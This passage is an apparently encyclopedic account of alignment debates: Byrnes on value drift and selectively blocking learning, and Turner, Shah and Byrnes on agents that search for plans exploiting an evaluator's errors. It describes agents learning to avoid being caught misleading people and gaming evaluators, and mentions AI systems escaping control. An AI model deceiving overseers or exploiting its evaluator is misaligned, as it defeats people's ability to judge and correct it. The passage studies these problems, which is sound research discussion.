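If developers stop this training, the agent's desires will depend on which experiences it happened to have first, which makes them harder to predict. Byrnes thinks a more serious problem is that the agent's concepts keep changing as it learns. Suppose it values helpfulness and considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. This fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. A person would decide by consulting their own moral reactions, but the agent might have nothing equivalent.

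Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty because "human flourishing" partly means "whatever is good" to them. When they apply the phrase to a strange new case, they draw on all their moral judgement without noticing. One commenter replied that language models already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human culture. Byrnes had anticipated this point in a footnote, arguing that such cases aren't as unfamiliar to a language model as they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

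Stopping after a fixed amount of training would work only if the agent learned the desires people want it to have before the ones they don't. Byrnes expects the reverse in some cases. For example, an agent would probably learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people react when they catch it.

He finds it more promising to block some updates and allow others. He suspects that human compassion works this way. On his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings when those others are physically present, and the brain pauses this learning when they are absent, so people don't gradually learn to stop caring about absent friends, even though they could often harm those friends without consequences.

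MCVL, a method from Opryshko and colleagues, is a working example of selective blocking, because its agents discard some of their experience instead of learning from it. But its test tasks were too simple to show what happens when an agent's concepts change.

Byrnes considers penalties on unfamiliar behaviour, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, a separate matter because they restrict what an agent does rather than what it wants. He also thinks they would be too restrictive, because he expects people to need AI systems that can independently carry out unconventional strategies to compete with other systems that have escaped control. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he was still struggling with two related dilemmas, about when to update an agent's gut reactions and how its values drift.

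### Turner's objection to evaluators

Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, argued in 2022 against designing agents to find plans that an evaluator will rate highly. A plan may get the highest rating because it is good or because it exploits the evaluator's errors, and the agent has no reason to prefer the good plan. Its search is therefore partly a search for ways to exploit those errors. This applies even if the agent never physically tampers with the evaluator, and even if the evaluator is a function inside the agent.

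He illustrates this with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices what distorts his mother's judgement, such as her attraction to his gym teacher, and starts to exploit it. The second child has no reason to use such tricks, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

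Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the agent. He thought penalising suspicious plans didn't solve the problem, because the penalty is part of the evaluation and must be right for every plan the agent might consider. He made an exception for agents with only a few simple actions, and for evaluators that approve only a short list of plans chosen in advance.

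He would instead use reward during training to give the agent values of its own, like those of the second child. Such an agent would still compare plans, but its values would also influence which plans it thought of. It could misjudge a plan, but it would try not to, because such mistakes would defeat its own purposes.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a planner of this kind carries out plans whose value it overestimates, but he didn't think that Turner's alternative avoided the problem. Someone has to give the agent its values, and they can get this wrong too. The second child might end up valuing difficult work instead of hard work, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. If developers want an agent to value diamonds but accidentally reward it for showing them pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value the pictures. It would then pursue that mistaken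 value as effectively as another agent would exploit an evaluator.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But an evaluator, he said, can fail completely if it greatly overrates just one of an enormous number of plans. Shah replied that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent can't find its errors. It could examine the agent's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan. He added that developers would need much the same oversight to notice that an agent was learning the wrong values.

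Byrnes thought Turner had conflated two situations. In the first, an agent does whatever its internal evaluator rates highly, which is true of almost any agent, including a person who acts on what seems like a good idea. In the second, the agent thinks about its own evaluator and makes a high rating its goal, like a person who cares only about feeling good. Byrnes considered the second much more worrying. He thought the first could lead to the second in powerful agents that learn from reward, but didn't have to. Turner replied that he couldn't find anything they disagreed on.

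TD-MPC planners belong to the first situation. They rank plans by a critic's score and have no concept of the critic, but their searches still find its errors, so an agent can fool its evaluator without wanting to. Considering fewer plans can reduce the problem, as it did for Bakshi and Bose's robot, but Shah points out that this isn't safe in itself, because it also matters how the agent came up with those plans. None of these planners has values that shape its search as Turner proposes, so their results don't show whether such an agent would make fewer or less serious mistakes.
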